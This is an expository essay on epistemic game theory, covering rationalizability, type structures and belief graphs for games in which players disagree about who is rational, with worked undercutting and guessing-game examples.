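# Solution concepts for games in which rationality is not commonly believed

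## Rationality, belief in rationality and the common-belief benchmark

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several people each choose an action and each person's result depends on what all of them choose. A solution concept is a rule that picks out the outcomes a theorist should expect in each game of some class. The best known is Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which nobody would gain by changing only their own action. Most solution concepts rest on the assumption that the players are rational, that they believe one another to be rational, that they believe they all believe this, and so on without end.

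Epistemic game theory makes assumptions about players' rationality and beliefs explicit and derives their consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it took shape in the 1980s as a response to research that kept refining Nash equilibrium by intuitive judgements about rational play. Nobody in the field treats common belief in rationality as a description of real people. Dekel and Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2015) compares it to perfect competition, as a useful benchmark that is "not meant to be descriptively accurate". To work out what can still be predicted when, for example, only some players believe the others are rational, or the belief stops after two steps, a theorist first has to know what each level of belief contributes to the prediction.

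### Rational choice in a game

A finite game in strategic form consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing one another's choices, so each player, say Ann, has to form a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over the other players' actions. An action is a best reply to a conjecture if no other action has a higher expected payoff under it. Ann is rational if she chooses a best reply to the conjecture she holds.

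Rationality requires only that a player choose a best reply to her conjecture, which may be inaccurate or even silly. A theorist who does not know her conjecture can therefore rule out only the actions that no conjecture would support. An action that is a best reply to at least one conjecture is called justifiable.

The undercutting game, which Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, use as their main example, shows how little this excludes. Take the version with five numbers. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 5. A player earns 1 for naming the number exactly one below the other's, or for naming 1 when the other names 1 too. Every other combination earns that player 0. Ann's payoffs are these:

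| Ann names | Bob names 1 | Bob names 2 | Bob names 3 | Bob names 4 | Bob names 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4, drawn with equal chances | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or some random mixture of actions, has a higher expected payoff whatever the others do. Naming 5 always earns 0, but no single number strictly dominates it, because each of the other four also earns 0 in some column. The mixture in the last row, which gives the four lower numbers equal probability, does strictly dominate it. Exactly one of those numbers earns the point whatever Bob names, so the mixture's expected payoff is always a quarter. Any mixture that dominates 5 must give some weight to all four lower numbers, since only 4 earns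 anything against 5, only 3 against 4, only 2 against 3, and only 1 against 1. The mixture is a benchmark for the theorist, and players don't need to randomize for the result to matter.

In a finite game the strictly dominated actions are exactly the unjustifiable ones, a result that Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, credit to the economist David Pearce. If a mixture beats an action against everything Bob might do, it also beats it on average under any conjecture, so at least one action in the mixture must beat it under that conjecture. Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, adapts Pearce's argument to prove the converse. Suppose one of Ann's actions is not a best reply to any conjecture. In a side game, Ann picks an action and Bob pays her the amount by which it outperforms the suspect one. This game has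 a Nash equilibrium in mixtures. Bob's equilibrium mixture is a possible conjecture for Ann, and since the suspect action is not a best reply to it, her own equilibrium mixture must gain something against it. Bob's mixture keeps that gain as low as he can, so her mixture gains at least as much against each of his actions and therefore strictly dominates the suspect action. For the number 5, the guaranteed gain is the quarter in the table.

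Naming 4, by contrast, can be rational for Ann, because 4 is the best reply to the conjecture that Bob names 5. It is rational only if the probability she gives to Bob's naming 5 is at least as large as each of the probabilities she gives to his naming 4, to his naming 3, and to his naming 1 or 2. These four probabilities sum to one, so the first must be at least a quarter. Ann can therefore rationally name 4 only if she gives a probability of at least a quarter to Bob's making a choice that no conjecture could justify.

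### Four separate claims

Belief without a stated probability means belief with probability 1. Ann believes that it will rain if she gives rain probability 1, and she may be wrong. Knowledge cannot be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes knowledge as a "hard" attitude, which is always true and which no new information can overturn, and belief as a "soft" one, which may be mistaken. The older literature tends to speak of knowledge where belief would be enough. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, write that a player "knows" the others are rational, but their formal condition requires only that every action and state of mind the player thinks possible for the others is consistent with their being rational, so the player may be wrong.

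With belief so understood, four claims about Ann and Bob come apart:

1. Ann is rational. She chooses a best reply to her own conjecture.
2. Ann believes Bob rational. She gives probability 1 to his choosing a best reply to *his* conjecture, whatever she thinks that is. This is first-order belief in rationality.
3. Ann holds *m*th-order belief in rationality. She believes that Bob is rational and that he himself holds belief in rationality up to order *m* − 1.
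4. There is common belief in rationality. Both players hold *m*th-order belief in it for every *m*.

Only the first of these claims is about what players do. The other three are about beliefs, and none of them implies the first. Ann may be convinced that Bob is rational, that he thinks her rational, and so on at every level, and still name 5. Dekel and Siniscalchi point out that believing in an event does not make it true, so common belief in rationality on its own does not restrict anyone's behaviour. They note an exception for models in which players also hold correct beliefs about themselves, since a player who believes herself rational in such a model must be so. In other models, the assumption that yields predictions is rationality *and* common belief in rationality. The first claim does not imply the second either, as Ann showed when she rationally named 4.

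### Deleting actions round by round

If Ann is rational, she does not name 5. If she also believes that Bob is rational, she assigns zero probability to his naming 5, so 4 would earn her nothing and she does not name it. If she also believes that Bob believes she is rational, she does not name 3 either, by the same reasoning. A recursion formalizes this reasoning for any finite game.

For each player, let *S*(0) be the set of all the player's actions. Given every player's *S*(*m*), let *S*(*m* + 1) be the set of the player's actions that are best replies to some conjecture that assigns probability 1 to the other players choosing from their own sets *S*(*m*). The actions in *S*(*m*) are called *m*-rationalizable, and an action is rationalizable if it belongs to *S*(*m*) for every *m*.

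In the five-number game, *S*(1) is {1, 2, 3, 4}, because each of these is the best reply to a conjecture that Bob names the number one higher, while 5 is not a best reply to any conjecture. In the second round, a conjecture may no longer give weight to 5. Since 4 earns a point only against 5, it now earns 0 for certain, whereas an even mixture of 1, 2 and 3 earns a third of a point, so *S*(2) is {1, 2, 3}. Removing 4 eliminates 3, which earns a point only against 4, so *S*(3) is {1, 2}. Removing 3 then eliminates 2, which earns a point only against 3, so *S*(4) is {1}. The set does not change after that, because 1 is a best reply to 1.

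Each round deletes one number, so a game with a hundred numbers would take 99 rounds to reach the same answer. Bernheim raised this concern in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984). He defined *k*-rationalizable strategies for people who check the consistency of their beliefs only up to level *k*, and proved that for large enough *k* these come arbitrarily close to the fully rationalizable ones. But he added that in practice *k* would probably be too small for anyone to rely on this result.

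The recursion also limits the level of reasoning an observer can attribute to a player from a choice. As Brandenburger and colleagues explain, a player whose action is *m*-rationalizable but not (*m* + 1)-rationalizable has reasoned about rationality to level *m* at most, where level 1 is rationality alone. Somebody who names 3 in the five-number game may be rational and believe the other player rational, but cannot also hold second-order belief. Naming 1 sets no upper limit on the player's level. It doesn't show that the level is high either, because a person who expects Bob to name 2 for no reason will also name 1.

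### Types: writing down beliefs about beliefs

Conjectures alone are not enough to state exactly who believes what about whom. Dekel and Siniscalchi give an example with two players who want to match heads with heads or tails with tails. Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and equally likely to expect heads or tails from her. This does not determine whether she believes he is rational. She may think that he chooses heads exactly when he expects heads, which is rational, or that he always chooses the opposite of what he expects, which is not. Her belief has to cover his action and his expectation jointly, and his expectation must in turn cover her action and her expectation jointly.

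The economist John Harsanyi introduced type structures as a manageable way to describe players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. A type structure lists some types for each player and assigns each type a joint probability distribution over the other players' actions and types. This distribution gives the type's conjecture, which is its belief about the others' actions. Because the others' types have conjectures too, it also gives the type's belief about those conjectures, and so on through every order. A type specifies a player's beliefs but not the player's action, so rationality is a property of a type paired with an action.

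For a small case, Brandenburger and colleagues shrink the undercutting game to three numbers and give each player the same three types. The number 3 is now the dominated one. Every type in the example is certain of a single action and a single type on the other side:

| Ann's type | Believes that Bob names | and that his type is | Her best reply | Believes Bob rational? | Holds second-order belief in rationality? |
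|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*1 | 1 | *t*1 | 1 | Yes | Yes, and every higher order |
| *t*2 | 2 | *t*3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| *t*3 | 3 | *t*3 | 2 | No | No |

An Ann of type *t*3 expects Bob to name 3, which is never a best reply, so she does not believe he is rational. She is rational herself if she names 2, her best reply. Type *t*2 expects Bob to be of type *t*3 and to name 2, which is that type's best reply, so she believes he is rational. But she also believes that he expects her to name 3, so her belief in rationality stops at the first order. Type *t*1 expects Bob to name 1, believes that he expects her to name 1, and so on, with both players rational at every order. An Ann of type *t*1 who names 1 therefore satisfies rationality and common belief in rationality.

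Types *t*1 and *t*2 both name 1, so that choice reveals little about a player's type. Ann may also be of type *t*1 while Bob is of type *t*3. She is then certain that he will name 1 and that he thinks she is rational, and she is wrong on both counts. She still holds common belief in rationality even though Bob does not, because it depends only on her own beliefs.

### The benchmark results

The central theorem is that, in any type structure, a player who is rational and holds (*m* − 1)th-order belief in rationality chooses an *m*-rationalizable action. The orders differ by one because the first round of deletion requires only the player's own rationality. Tan and Werlang proved this for every finite order, first showing that a player with *l* layers of "knowledge" of rationality considers possible only those actions of the others that survive *l* rounds. They also stated the converse, that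 for each action surviving *l* + 1 rounds there is a full hierarchy of beliefs with *l* such layers under which the action is optimal, so no sharper prediction follows from these assumptions alone.

A given type structure may still predict only part of the *m*-rationalizable set, because it may lack the beliefs that would justify some of these actions. If the three-number example contains only type *t*1, the only rational choice is 1, although 2 is also 1-rationalizable. Similarly, if no type in the five-number game gives any weight to 5, nobody can rationally name 4. The predictions equal the *m*-rationalizable set for every *m* when the type structure is complete, which means that every possible belief about the others' actions and types belongs to some type in the structure. Whether to require completeness depends partly on what one wants to model. Using a small structure amounts to further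 assuming that the players share certain restrictions on their beliefs, perhaps from custom. Without evidence for such restrictions, a theorist should not use them to exclude actions.

As the order of belief in rationality rises without limit, the prediction becomes the set of rationalizable actions. Bernheim (1984) and Pearce (1984, *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*) arrived at this concept independently. Bernheim assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that every player maximises expected payoff given some probabilistic assessment of those events. He and Pearce required a player's conjecture to treat the choices of different opponents as statistically independent. This requirement makes no difference with two players but can shrink the set with three or more. Tan and Werlang obtain the smaller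 set by adding common knowledge that players act independently. The recursion given earlier, like Dekel and Siniscalchi's, allows correlated conjectures, so it coincides with the repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions.

Rationalizability predicts less than Nash equilibrium does, as a game from *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler, 2020) shows. Ann chooses between *U*, *M* and *D*, and Bob between *L*, *C* and *R*. The pair (*U*, *L*) gives them 4 each, (*M*, *C*) gives them 5 each, and the mismatches (*U*, *C*) and (*M*, *L*) give them 1 each. Bob's *R* is strictly dominated, and Ann's *D* is worth choosing only against *R*, so both are eliminated within two rounds and the other four actions survive. Ann may now choose *U* because she is certain of *L*, while Bob chooses *C* because he is certain of *M*. Both are rational and hold common belief in rationality,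 yet they get 1 each from a pair of actions that is not an equilibrium. They are right about each other's rationality but wrong about each other's choices, and common belief in rationality does not rule out such mistakes.

Common belief in rationality is also more than one needs to reach this prediction in a finite game. Because there are finitely many actions to delete, the procedure stops after some number *M* of rounds, and rationality with belief of order *M* − 1 already yields the rationalizable actions. Third-order belief is enough in the five-number undercutting game. The hundred-number version takes 98th-order belief, which is still finite, though few people would think it realistic.

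Friedenberg and Keisler show that the textbook version of the benchmark is false as it stands. According to that version, the rationalizable actions in a complete type structure are exactly those consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. For every finite two-player game in which no player has an action that is a best reply to every conjecture, such as the undercutting game, they construct a complete type structure that yields the *m*-rationalizable actions at every finite order *m* but contains no state with rationality and common belief in rationality.

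Every finite order of belief in rationality can hold for some type even when common belief in rationality holds for none. For any rationalizable action, the set of types for which choosing it is consistent with rationality and *m*th-order belief in rationality is never empty, but it shrinks as *m* grows. Common belief requires one type that belongs to all of these sets, and a shrinking sequence of non-empty sets need not have a common member. For example, no whole number belongs to all of the sets of whole numbers above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on. In one construction, each type is an infinite sequence of natural numbers, and one entry caps the number of orders of belief in rationality that the type can satisfy. Some types have arbitrarily high caps, but each cap is finite, so no type satisfies every order.

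The textbook claim can be restored by requiring a richer type structure. It holds if the sets of types are compact and the map from types to beliefs is continuous, and Dekel and Siniscalchi build both conditions into their definition of a type structure. Friedenberg and Keisler prefer a condition that is easier to interpret, which is that the structure contains every hierarchy of beliefs that arises in some finite type structure. They attribute the problem to the fact that a structure can contain all possible beliefs *about its own types* and still omit some hierarchies of beliefs about play. This matters little for predictions in finite games, since every finite-order result still holds and finite orders suffice. However, a model's apparently technical conditions can determine whether the benchmark assumption is satisfiable in it. For games with infinitely many actions, Zoble proves that,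 if the continuum hypothesis is true, there is a game with a rationalizable action that is not consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality.

### Where the benchmark can give way

The chain of beliefs can be weakened in several places, with different effects. Players may believe that only some of the others are rational. Ann may trust Bob's rationality but not Carol's, and may think that Bob sees Carol differently. Belief graphs record these patterns with an arrow from each believer to each person that believer takes to be rational. Players may also be less than certain that others are rational. Probability 1 is a demanding requirement, and sometimes stronger than the deletion needs. In the five-number game, Ann will name 4 only if she gives a probability of at least one quarter to Bob naming 5, which he would not do if he were rational. So she will not name 4 once she gives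 his rationality a probability above three quarters. Models of *p*-belief generalize this by having players give others' rationality a probability of at least *p*.

A third way common belief in rationality can fail is that belief stops at a finite order, and the *m*-rationalizable sets already show what is lost when it does. Games in which players move in turn add another difficulty. Tan and Werlang report the economist Philip Reny's observation that common knowledge of rationality cannot hold at every point of such a game, because play reaches some points only if somebody has acted irrationally. The players then need to decide what to believe after a move that a rational opponent would not have made.

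In all these cases, somebody has to allow for a player who may be irrational, and the theorist has to specify what such a player might do. The cautious assumption is that the player might do anything. A player is irrational when their action is not a best reply to their conjecture, so even a sensible-looking action can be irrational. For example, Bob is irrational if he names 1 while certain that Ann will name 5, although 1 is the only rationalizable number. So if Ann believes only that Bob is irrational, her conjecture about his choice is unrestricted, and if she is rational she may name anything from 1 to 4. Her doubt about Bob's rationality undoes only the deletions that relied on it.

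The other answer is that irrational players follow a rule the others know, which gives much sharper predictions. If Ann is certain that Bob always names 3, the average of the five numbers, she names 2. If she thinks he picks each number with equal probability, she names 1, which earns her two fifths on average, while every other number earns a fifth or less. If his rule is to name 5, she names 4. Each rule narrows Ann's four possible actions to a different one, so the prediction for a rational Ann depends on whether the theorist has the right rule for Bob. Level-k models start from a rule of this kind, which Brandenburger and colleagues call an anchor, and build the behaviour of more sophisticated players on top of it.

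## Belief graphs: predictions when players disagree about who is rational

Under common belief in rationality, all players believe that everyone is rational, believe that everyone believes this, and so on. In many groups, trust is less uniform. Suppose two adults, Ann and Bob, play a game with a child, Carol. The adults may believe that each other is rational but not that Carol is. Carol may reason as well as they do, and she may or may not have noticed that they underrate her. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, represent such patterns of trust as directed graphs and derive a prediction from each. A player who does not believe another is rational cautiously assumes that the other might do anything.

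### Nodes, arrows and imagined people

In a belief graph, each node stands for a rational agent and is labelled with a player's name. An arrow from Ann's node to Bob's means that Ann believes Bob is rational. An irrational player has no node, because Shi and Naumov assume that irrational agents act arbitrarily and hold no beliefs about anyone's rationality. Such beliefs would not change the prediction anyway, since an irrational agent would not act on them.

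Their main example has four versions. Ann and Bob trust each other in all of them, and the rest varies:

| Situation | Who believes whom rational |
|---|---|
| Common belief | Ann ⇄ Bob, Ann ⇄ Carol, Bob ⇄ Carol |
| Carol irrational | Ann ⇄ Bob |
| Carol rational and aware that the others underrate her | Ann ⇄ Bob, Carol → Ann, Carol → Bob |
| Carol rational but unaware of it | Ann ⇄ Bob; separately, Carol ⇄ imagined Ann, Carol ⇄ imagined Bob, imagined Ann ⇄ imagined Bob |

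The unaware Carol wrongly believes that all three of them trust one another, so the Ann and Bob she imagines differ from the real ones. Shi and Naumov call such imagined people doxastic agents and give them their own nodes. The imagined Ann has an arrow to Carol that the real Ann lacks. When Carol is aware of her position, her picture of the other two is accurate, so her arrows can lead to the real Ann and Bob.

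Belief graphs follow a few rules. No arrow joins two nodes with the same name, so the graph leaves out what people believe about themselves. From any node, at most one arrow leads to a node with a given name, so Ann cannot hold two different pictures of Bob. Each rational player has one node marked as real. Every other node must lie on a path that starts from a real player, because an agent who appears in no real player's chain of beliefs would have no effect.

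Each path of arrows represents a statement about beliefs. The path from Carol to Ann to Bob means that Carol believes that Ann believes that Bob is rational. This is because Carol's arrow to Ann means that Carol believes that Ann is rational and that Ann holds every belief represented by a path from Ann's node. The shortest path is a single node, which means that the agent is rational. Paths can also revisit nodes, so a finite graph can represent infinitely many statements. For example, the two arrows between Ann and Bob give "Ann believes that Bob is rational", "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann is rational" and so on, which is common belief in rationality between the two of them.

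A belief graph cannot show that Ann thinks Bob is irrational but also thinks he considers Carol rational. A path from Ann through Bob to Carol has to begin with an arrow from Ann to Bob, and that arrow means she thinks Bob is rational. People can surely hold this pair of beliefs, but leaving it out does not change the prediction. If Ann thinks Bob is irrational, she cannot rule out any of his actions, whatever he thinks of Carol. For the same reason, a missing arrow can stand for either a belief that someone is irrational or no opinion about whether they are rational.

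### Elimination along the arrows

At the start every node holds all the actions of its agent. In each round the theorist looks at every node and supposes two things:

- Each agent to whom an arrow leads from that node keeps to the actions that survived the previous round at the arrow's end.
- Every other agent may choose any action at all.

The theorist then deletes each action that does worse than some other single action against every combination of choices these suppositions allow. The theorist keeps an action that only a mixture of actions beats, a simplification whose consequences are discussed below.

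The first round uses only each agent's own rationality. The second uses the arrows that leave the node, the third uses paths of two arrows, and each later round uses belief sequences one step longer. The theorist does not have to list these sequences, because the previous round's results at the neighbouring nodes already contain what they imply.

Deletions are permanent. The first round can only remove actions, so each node faces the same combinations or fewer in the second round. An action that loses against every combination still does so when some combinations are removed, so actions deleted in the first round stay deleted, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Each node keeps at least one action, because a finite set of actions cannot all beat one another in a circle. Since there are finitely many nodes and actions, some round eventually deletes nothing, and every later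 round repeats it. In the five-node graph with ten actions per player, at most 45 deletions are possible, nine at each node.

The resulting solution concept, doxastic rationalizability, assigns each rational player the actions left at that player's real node and each irrational player all of that player's actions. The sets at the imagined agents' nodes are only steps in the calculation.

### Two thirds of the average, four times

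Shi and Naumov apply the procedure to a small guessing game. Ann, Bob and Carol each name a whole number from 1 to 10. A player's target is two thirds of the average of the *other* two numbers, which is a third of their sum, and each player prefers to be closer to their own target. Shi and Naumov introduce the game as a contest that the closest player wins, but the calculation depends on the preference for closeness. If only winning mattered, 8 would survive the first round, because it wins against two 10s and no other number can do better than win.

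The surviving numbers always run from 1 up to some maximum. A player's new maximum is the sum of the highest numbers that the other two might name, divided by three and rounded to the nearest whole number. Larger numbers are eliminated because they are further than the new maximum from every possible target, while smaller numbers stay because each is the closest one to some possible target.

| Player and situation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
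|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, under common belief | 1–7 | 1–5 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Ann and Bob, in the other three situations | 1–7 | 1–6 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| Carol, irrational | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Carol, aware | 1–7 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Carol, unaware | 1–7 | 1–5 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1 |

Under common belief in rationality, the highest possible target is a third of 20, or 6⅔, so nobody names more than 7. Since everyone believes this of everyone else, the highest target drops to a third of 14, and the maximum choice becomes 5. Each player's maximum keeps falling because the other two players' maxima have fallen, and their sums of 10, 6 and 4 lower it to 3, 2 and finally 1.

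When Carol is irrational, that loop includes only two people. In the second round, Ann believes Bob will name at most 7, but Carol may still name 10. A third of 17 is 5⅔, so 6 survives. In the next round, Bob's maximum is 6, a third of 16 is 5⅓, and the limit becomes 5. The process stops there because a third of 15 is exactly 5. Ann and Bob have common belief in rationality between themselves, but they cannot get below 5 because neither has an arrow that would limit Carol.

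If Carol is rational and knows that Ann and Bob underrate her, nothing changes for them because their arrows are the same as before. Carol's arrows lead to Ann and Bob, so she can use each of their results one round later. Their maxima of 7, 6 and 5 give her sums of 14, 12 and 10, and so maxima of 5, 4 and 3. Her maximum then stays at 3 because theirs stay at 5.

The unaware Carol names 1 because her node and the two imagined ones form a closed group in which everyone trusts everyone, so the calculation is the same as under common belief. The prediction for the real Ann and Bob is still 1 to 5. In both cases Carol is equally rational and believes that Ann and Bob are rational. Her second-order belief that they trust her in return narrows her possible numbers from three to one.

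### What one more arrow does

Adding a belief in somebody's rationality never enlarges the believer's set of surviving actions. To prove this, suppose we add an arrow to any belief graph from Ann's node to the node of an agent she did not previously believe to be rational. We need to show that after every round, the set at each node of the new graph is contained in the set at the same node of the old one.

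Before the first round the sets are equal. Suppose the claim holds after some round, and take any node in the next. If both graphs have an arrow from the node to an agent, the new graph allows that agent only actions that the old graph also allows. If neither graph has an arrow to the agent, both allow every action. If only the new graph has the arrow, the old graph allows every action, so the new graph cannot allow more. Every combination of choices that the node faces in the new graph is therefore one it also faces in the old graph. An action that loses against all the old combinations also loses against all the new ones, so every action deleted in the old graph is also deleted in the new graph, and the claim holds after this round too. If the added arrow leads to a newly imagined agent with further arrows, the same argument works for all the nodes of the old graph.

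In the guessing game, suppose we give the aware Carol separate copies of Ann and Bob in her mind, with the same arrows as the originals. This changes nothing, and she can still choose 1 to 3. If the imagined Ann now trusts Carol but the imagined Bob does not, working through the rounds shows that the imagined Bob can go as high as 4 and the imagined Ann only as high as 2, so Carol can choose 1 or 2. If we also add an arrow from the imagined Bob to Carol, she can choose only 1. Carol's own arrows stay the same throughout, but extra trust anywhere along her paths can narrow her choice and never widens it.

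The proof needs a definition of a bad action with the property that Apt and Zvesper (2010), in *The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games*, call monotonicity. This means that an action that is acceptable against some set of possibilities must stay acceptable when more possibilities are added. They report that strict dominance by a single action, strict dominance by a mixture and the best-reply test all have this property, provided that each action is always compared with all the player's original actions, as it is in a belief graph. Weak dominance lacks it. One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. In an example of theirs, Ann gets 1 from *D* whatever Bob does, while *U* gives her 1 if he chooses *L* and 0 if he chooses *R*. As long as *R* is possible, *D* weakly dominates *U*. Suppose, as a variation on their game, that *L*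 is always better for Bob. Once Ann trusts him, she rules out *R*, the two actions tie, and *U* is no longer weakly dominated. If weakly dominated actions are deleted, trusting Bob therefore widens Ann's choice from one action to two.

A smaller set gives a more precise prediction, but it may be wrong. The unaware Carol is certain that Ann and Bob will both name 1. Each may in fact name any number from 1 to 5, so she is wrong for 24 of the 25 possible pairs. If both name 5, her target is 3⅓, and her choice of 1 misses it by 2⅓, while 3 would have missed by only ⅓. Her choice is the closest available number to the target for only six of the 25 pairs. The aware Carol, who has fewer beliefs about being trusted, correctly expects that Ann and Bob may each name any number from 1 to 5.

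Ann and Bob are also mistaken about Carol, but their mistake is safer because they allow her any number, so nothing she does can surprise them. Their doubt instead makes the predictions less precise. For Ann, 5 is the closest number only if the other two numbers add up to at least 14. Since Bob names at most 5, Carol would have to name 9 or 10, and a rational Carol never goes above 7. The top of Ann's range is therefore the closest number only if Carol makes a choice that she will not make. In general, a real player's prediction about somebody they trust can fail only when their arrow leads to an imagined agent instead of the real one. A missing arrow makes predictions less precise but cannot by itself make one false.

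### Mixtures, and why they matter

In the five-number undercutting game, the procedure deletes no numbers for either player in any belief graph, including the one for common belief in rationality, because only a mixed strategy dominates 5.

Allowing mixtures would restore the familiar result that only 1 survives, if there are arrows in both directions. With only an arrow from Ann to Bob, Bob keeps 1 to 4 and Ann keeps 1 to 3, because only Ann can use the other player's rationality. The general results would still hold, since dominance by mixtures is also monotonic. Mixtures would make no difference in the guessing game, because every surviving number is the best reply to some specific pair of choices, so no mixture can dominate it.

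Shi and Naumov give three reasons for leaving out mixtures. It saves computation, it lets them cover players who can only rank outcomes or can rank only some of them, and they expect their proofs to extend to the fuller definition, though with heavier mathematics. The computational reason is not very strong for a finite game with payoffs in a table, because testing for dominance by a mixture is then a linear programme, a standard and tractable problem. The second reason is stronger, because a mixture can be compared with an action only if payoffs are numbers that one can average.

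Even so, a player who only ranks outcomes has reason to avoid 5 in the undercutting game. Whatever Ann expects from Bob, she thinks he may name at least one number, and some number of hers earns the point against it. That number never does worse than 5, which always earns nothing. This reasoning doesn't require measuring how much she values the point, and once 5 is eliminated, it also eliminates 4, then 3, then 2. Shi and Naumov cite the economist Tilman Börgers, who found in 1993 that the appropriate test for players who rank all outcomes lies between strict and weak dominance. A version of belief graphs built on such a test could solve the undercutting game without numerical payoffs.

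Until someone makes that change, the published procedure is still a safe way to rule out actions for players who maximise expected payoff, because it deletes only actions that the fuller test would also delete. An action's survival is much less informative, since the fuller test might still delete it.

### Trust without degrees

Belief graphs cannot show partial belief. If Ann is 90% sure that Carol is rational, the theorist must either draw an arrow for full belief or draw none, and neither is accurate. Leaving the arrow out can make the prediction much less precise. Suppose that payoffs in the guessing game fall by one point for each unit of distance, and that Ann is certain Bob will not exceed 5. If Carol is rational, she names at most 7, so Ann's target is at most 4, and naming 4 beats naming 5 by a full point. If Carol is not rational, 5 can beat 4 by at most a point. Ann therefore has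 no reason to name 5 if she thinks Carol is more likely than not to be rational. But a belief graph without the arrow keeps 5 on her list even when she is nearly certain that Carol is rational.

The rule that Ann has only one picture of Bob causes a related difficulty when she is sure that he is rational but unsure whether he trusts Carol. Given the result about added arrows, one workaround is to draw the less trusting Bob. His surviving set includes everything the more trusting Bob might do, so a prediction based on it covers both cases, though it may be wider than necessary.

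A belief graph without cycles has a longest path, so its chains of belief in rationality end after finitely many steps. Shi and Naumov link these graphs to cognitive hierarchy models, in which each player thinks that the others reason fewer steps. Liu and Ziegler (2025) connect those models with explicit restrictions on players' beliefs. The graphs reproduce the models' limited depth of reasoning but not the probabilities they attach to each level.

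Bai and Zhong (2026), in *Beyond Common Knowledge*, put weights on chains of nested beliefs. But their players choose each action with a probability equal to their confidence that it is safe, rather than looking for a best reply. The weights therefore do not turn belief graphs into a theory of rational players who are partly trusted.

### Is the prediction the only reasonable one?

Shi and Naumov call doxastic rationalizability "the unique reasonable prediction" when nothing is known beyond the pattern of beliefs. By this they mean that no agent would choose an action outside the predicted set, because the agent believes some other action is better, and that nobody can rule out an action inside the set without further assumptions.

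The undercutting game is a counterexample to the second part if "rational" has its usual meaning. The number 5 stays in the predicted set, even though it can be excluded just by assuming that Ann maximises her expected payoff, with no further assumption about anybody's beliefs. The claim is true of the weaker rationality that the procedure uses, in which an agent avoids only actions that another single action beats. Shi and Naumov start from the standard definition and adopt the weaker one for convenience.

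With numerical payoffs and mixtures allowed, the second part becomes correct, and a type structure shows why. Once the elimination finishes, each action left at a node is a best reply to some conjecture about the choices that the node allows. We create one type for each pair of a node and a surviving action, and give it that conjecture. Within the conjecture, we pair each action of a trusted agent with the type created for that action at the arrow's end, and pair the actions of untrusted agents with any types. Such a type believes that everyone to whom its node's arrows lead is rational, believes that they hold the same belief about everyone to whom *their* arrows lead, and so on along every path. A rational player with all the beliefs in the graph might therefore choose any surviving action. The construction for the unaware Carol's situation takes thirteen types (five each for the real Ann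 and Bob, and one each for Carol and her two imagined companions), plus at least one more for the Carol whom the adults do not trust.

Even in this repaired form, the prediction is only as narrow as the assumption about untrusted players allows. Ann and Bob end up with 1 to 5 because Carol might name anything. If they commonly believe that she always names 10, because she likes big numbers, their possibilities shrink to 4–7, then to 5–6, and finally to 5. If they commonly believe that she always names 1, both of them name 1. Both ends of their range therefore follow from ordinary ideas about how children play. A theorist who knows something about the untrusted player should use it, but a belief graph has no place to record it.

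### Type structures and earlier models

Type structures, the standard tool for describing beliefs about beliefs, can represent a player who does not believe the opponent is rational. A type can expect its opponent to choose a dominated action, as one of the types in the three-number undercutting game does. Shi and Naumov are therefore also mistaken when they say that type structures rest on common belief in rationality and do not formalise beliefs in rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy addresses the same confusion. It explains that studies of Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about payoffs, assume that everybody chooses optimally, but that this is a convention among researchers and not a feature of Harsanyi's formalism. Epistemic game theory uses the same formalism without assuming that everybody chooses optimally.

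A better complaint is that a type's description doesn't state whether the type believes the others are rational. This has to be worked out from the payoffs, and if the payoffs change, the same type may start or stop believing it. An arrow in a belief graph means the same thing in every game, so the graph is handier for a theorist who wants to fix who believes whom to be rational and then work out what that implies in different games.

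Shi and Naumov's claim to be first needs further qualification. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had explicitly modelled non-common belief in rationality. They set aside influence diagrams, which represent decisions and uncertainties as nodes in a network, because these diagrams contain no cycles and so cannot represent common belief as a belief graph does. But Gal and Pfeffer (2014), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, had already joined influence diagrams into larger networks that may contain cycles, to capture reasoning of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe". Each node of such a network is a mental model of the situation. In one of their examples, two baseball managers each think that the other will follow expert advice with probability 0.7 and choose a best reply with probability 0.3. This explicitly models less than full belief in an opponent's rationality,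 and it includes probabilities, which belief graphs lack.

Their networks also contain something very close to doxastic agents. In another example, the manager Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that his rival Alice believes a slow runner is fast. In that mental model, Alice always tells the runner to steal a base, but the real Alice knows that the runner is slow and never does. As with Carol, the model includes the difference between the real person and the imagined one.

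Other work had also dropped the assumption of common belief in rationality. *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Bach and Tsakas, 2014) imposes conditions on beliefs only between certain pairs of players, and these conditions neither require nor imply that players believe one another rational. *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information* (Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin) studies a wide class of departures from common belief in rationality.

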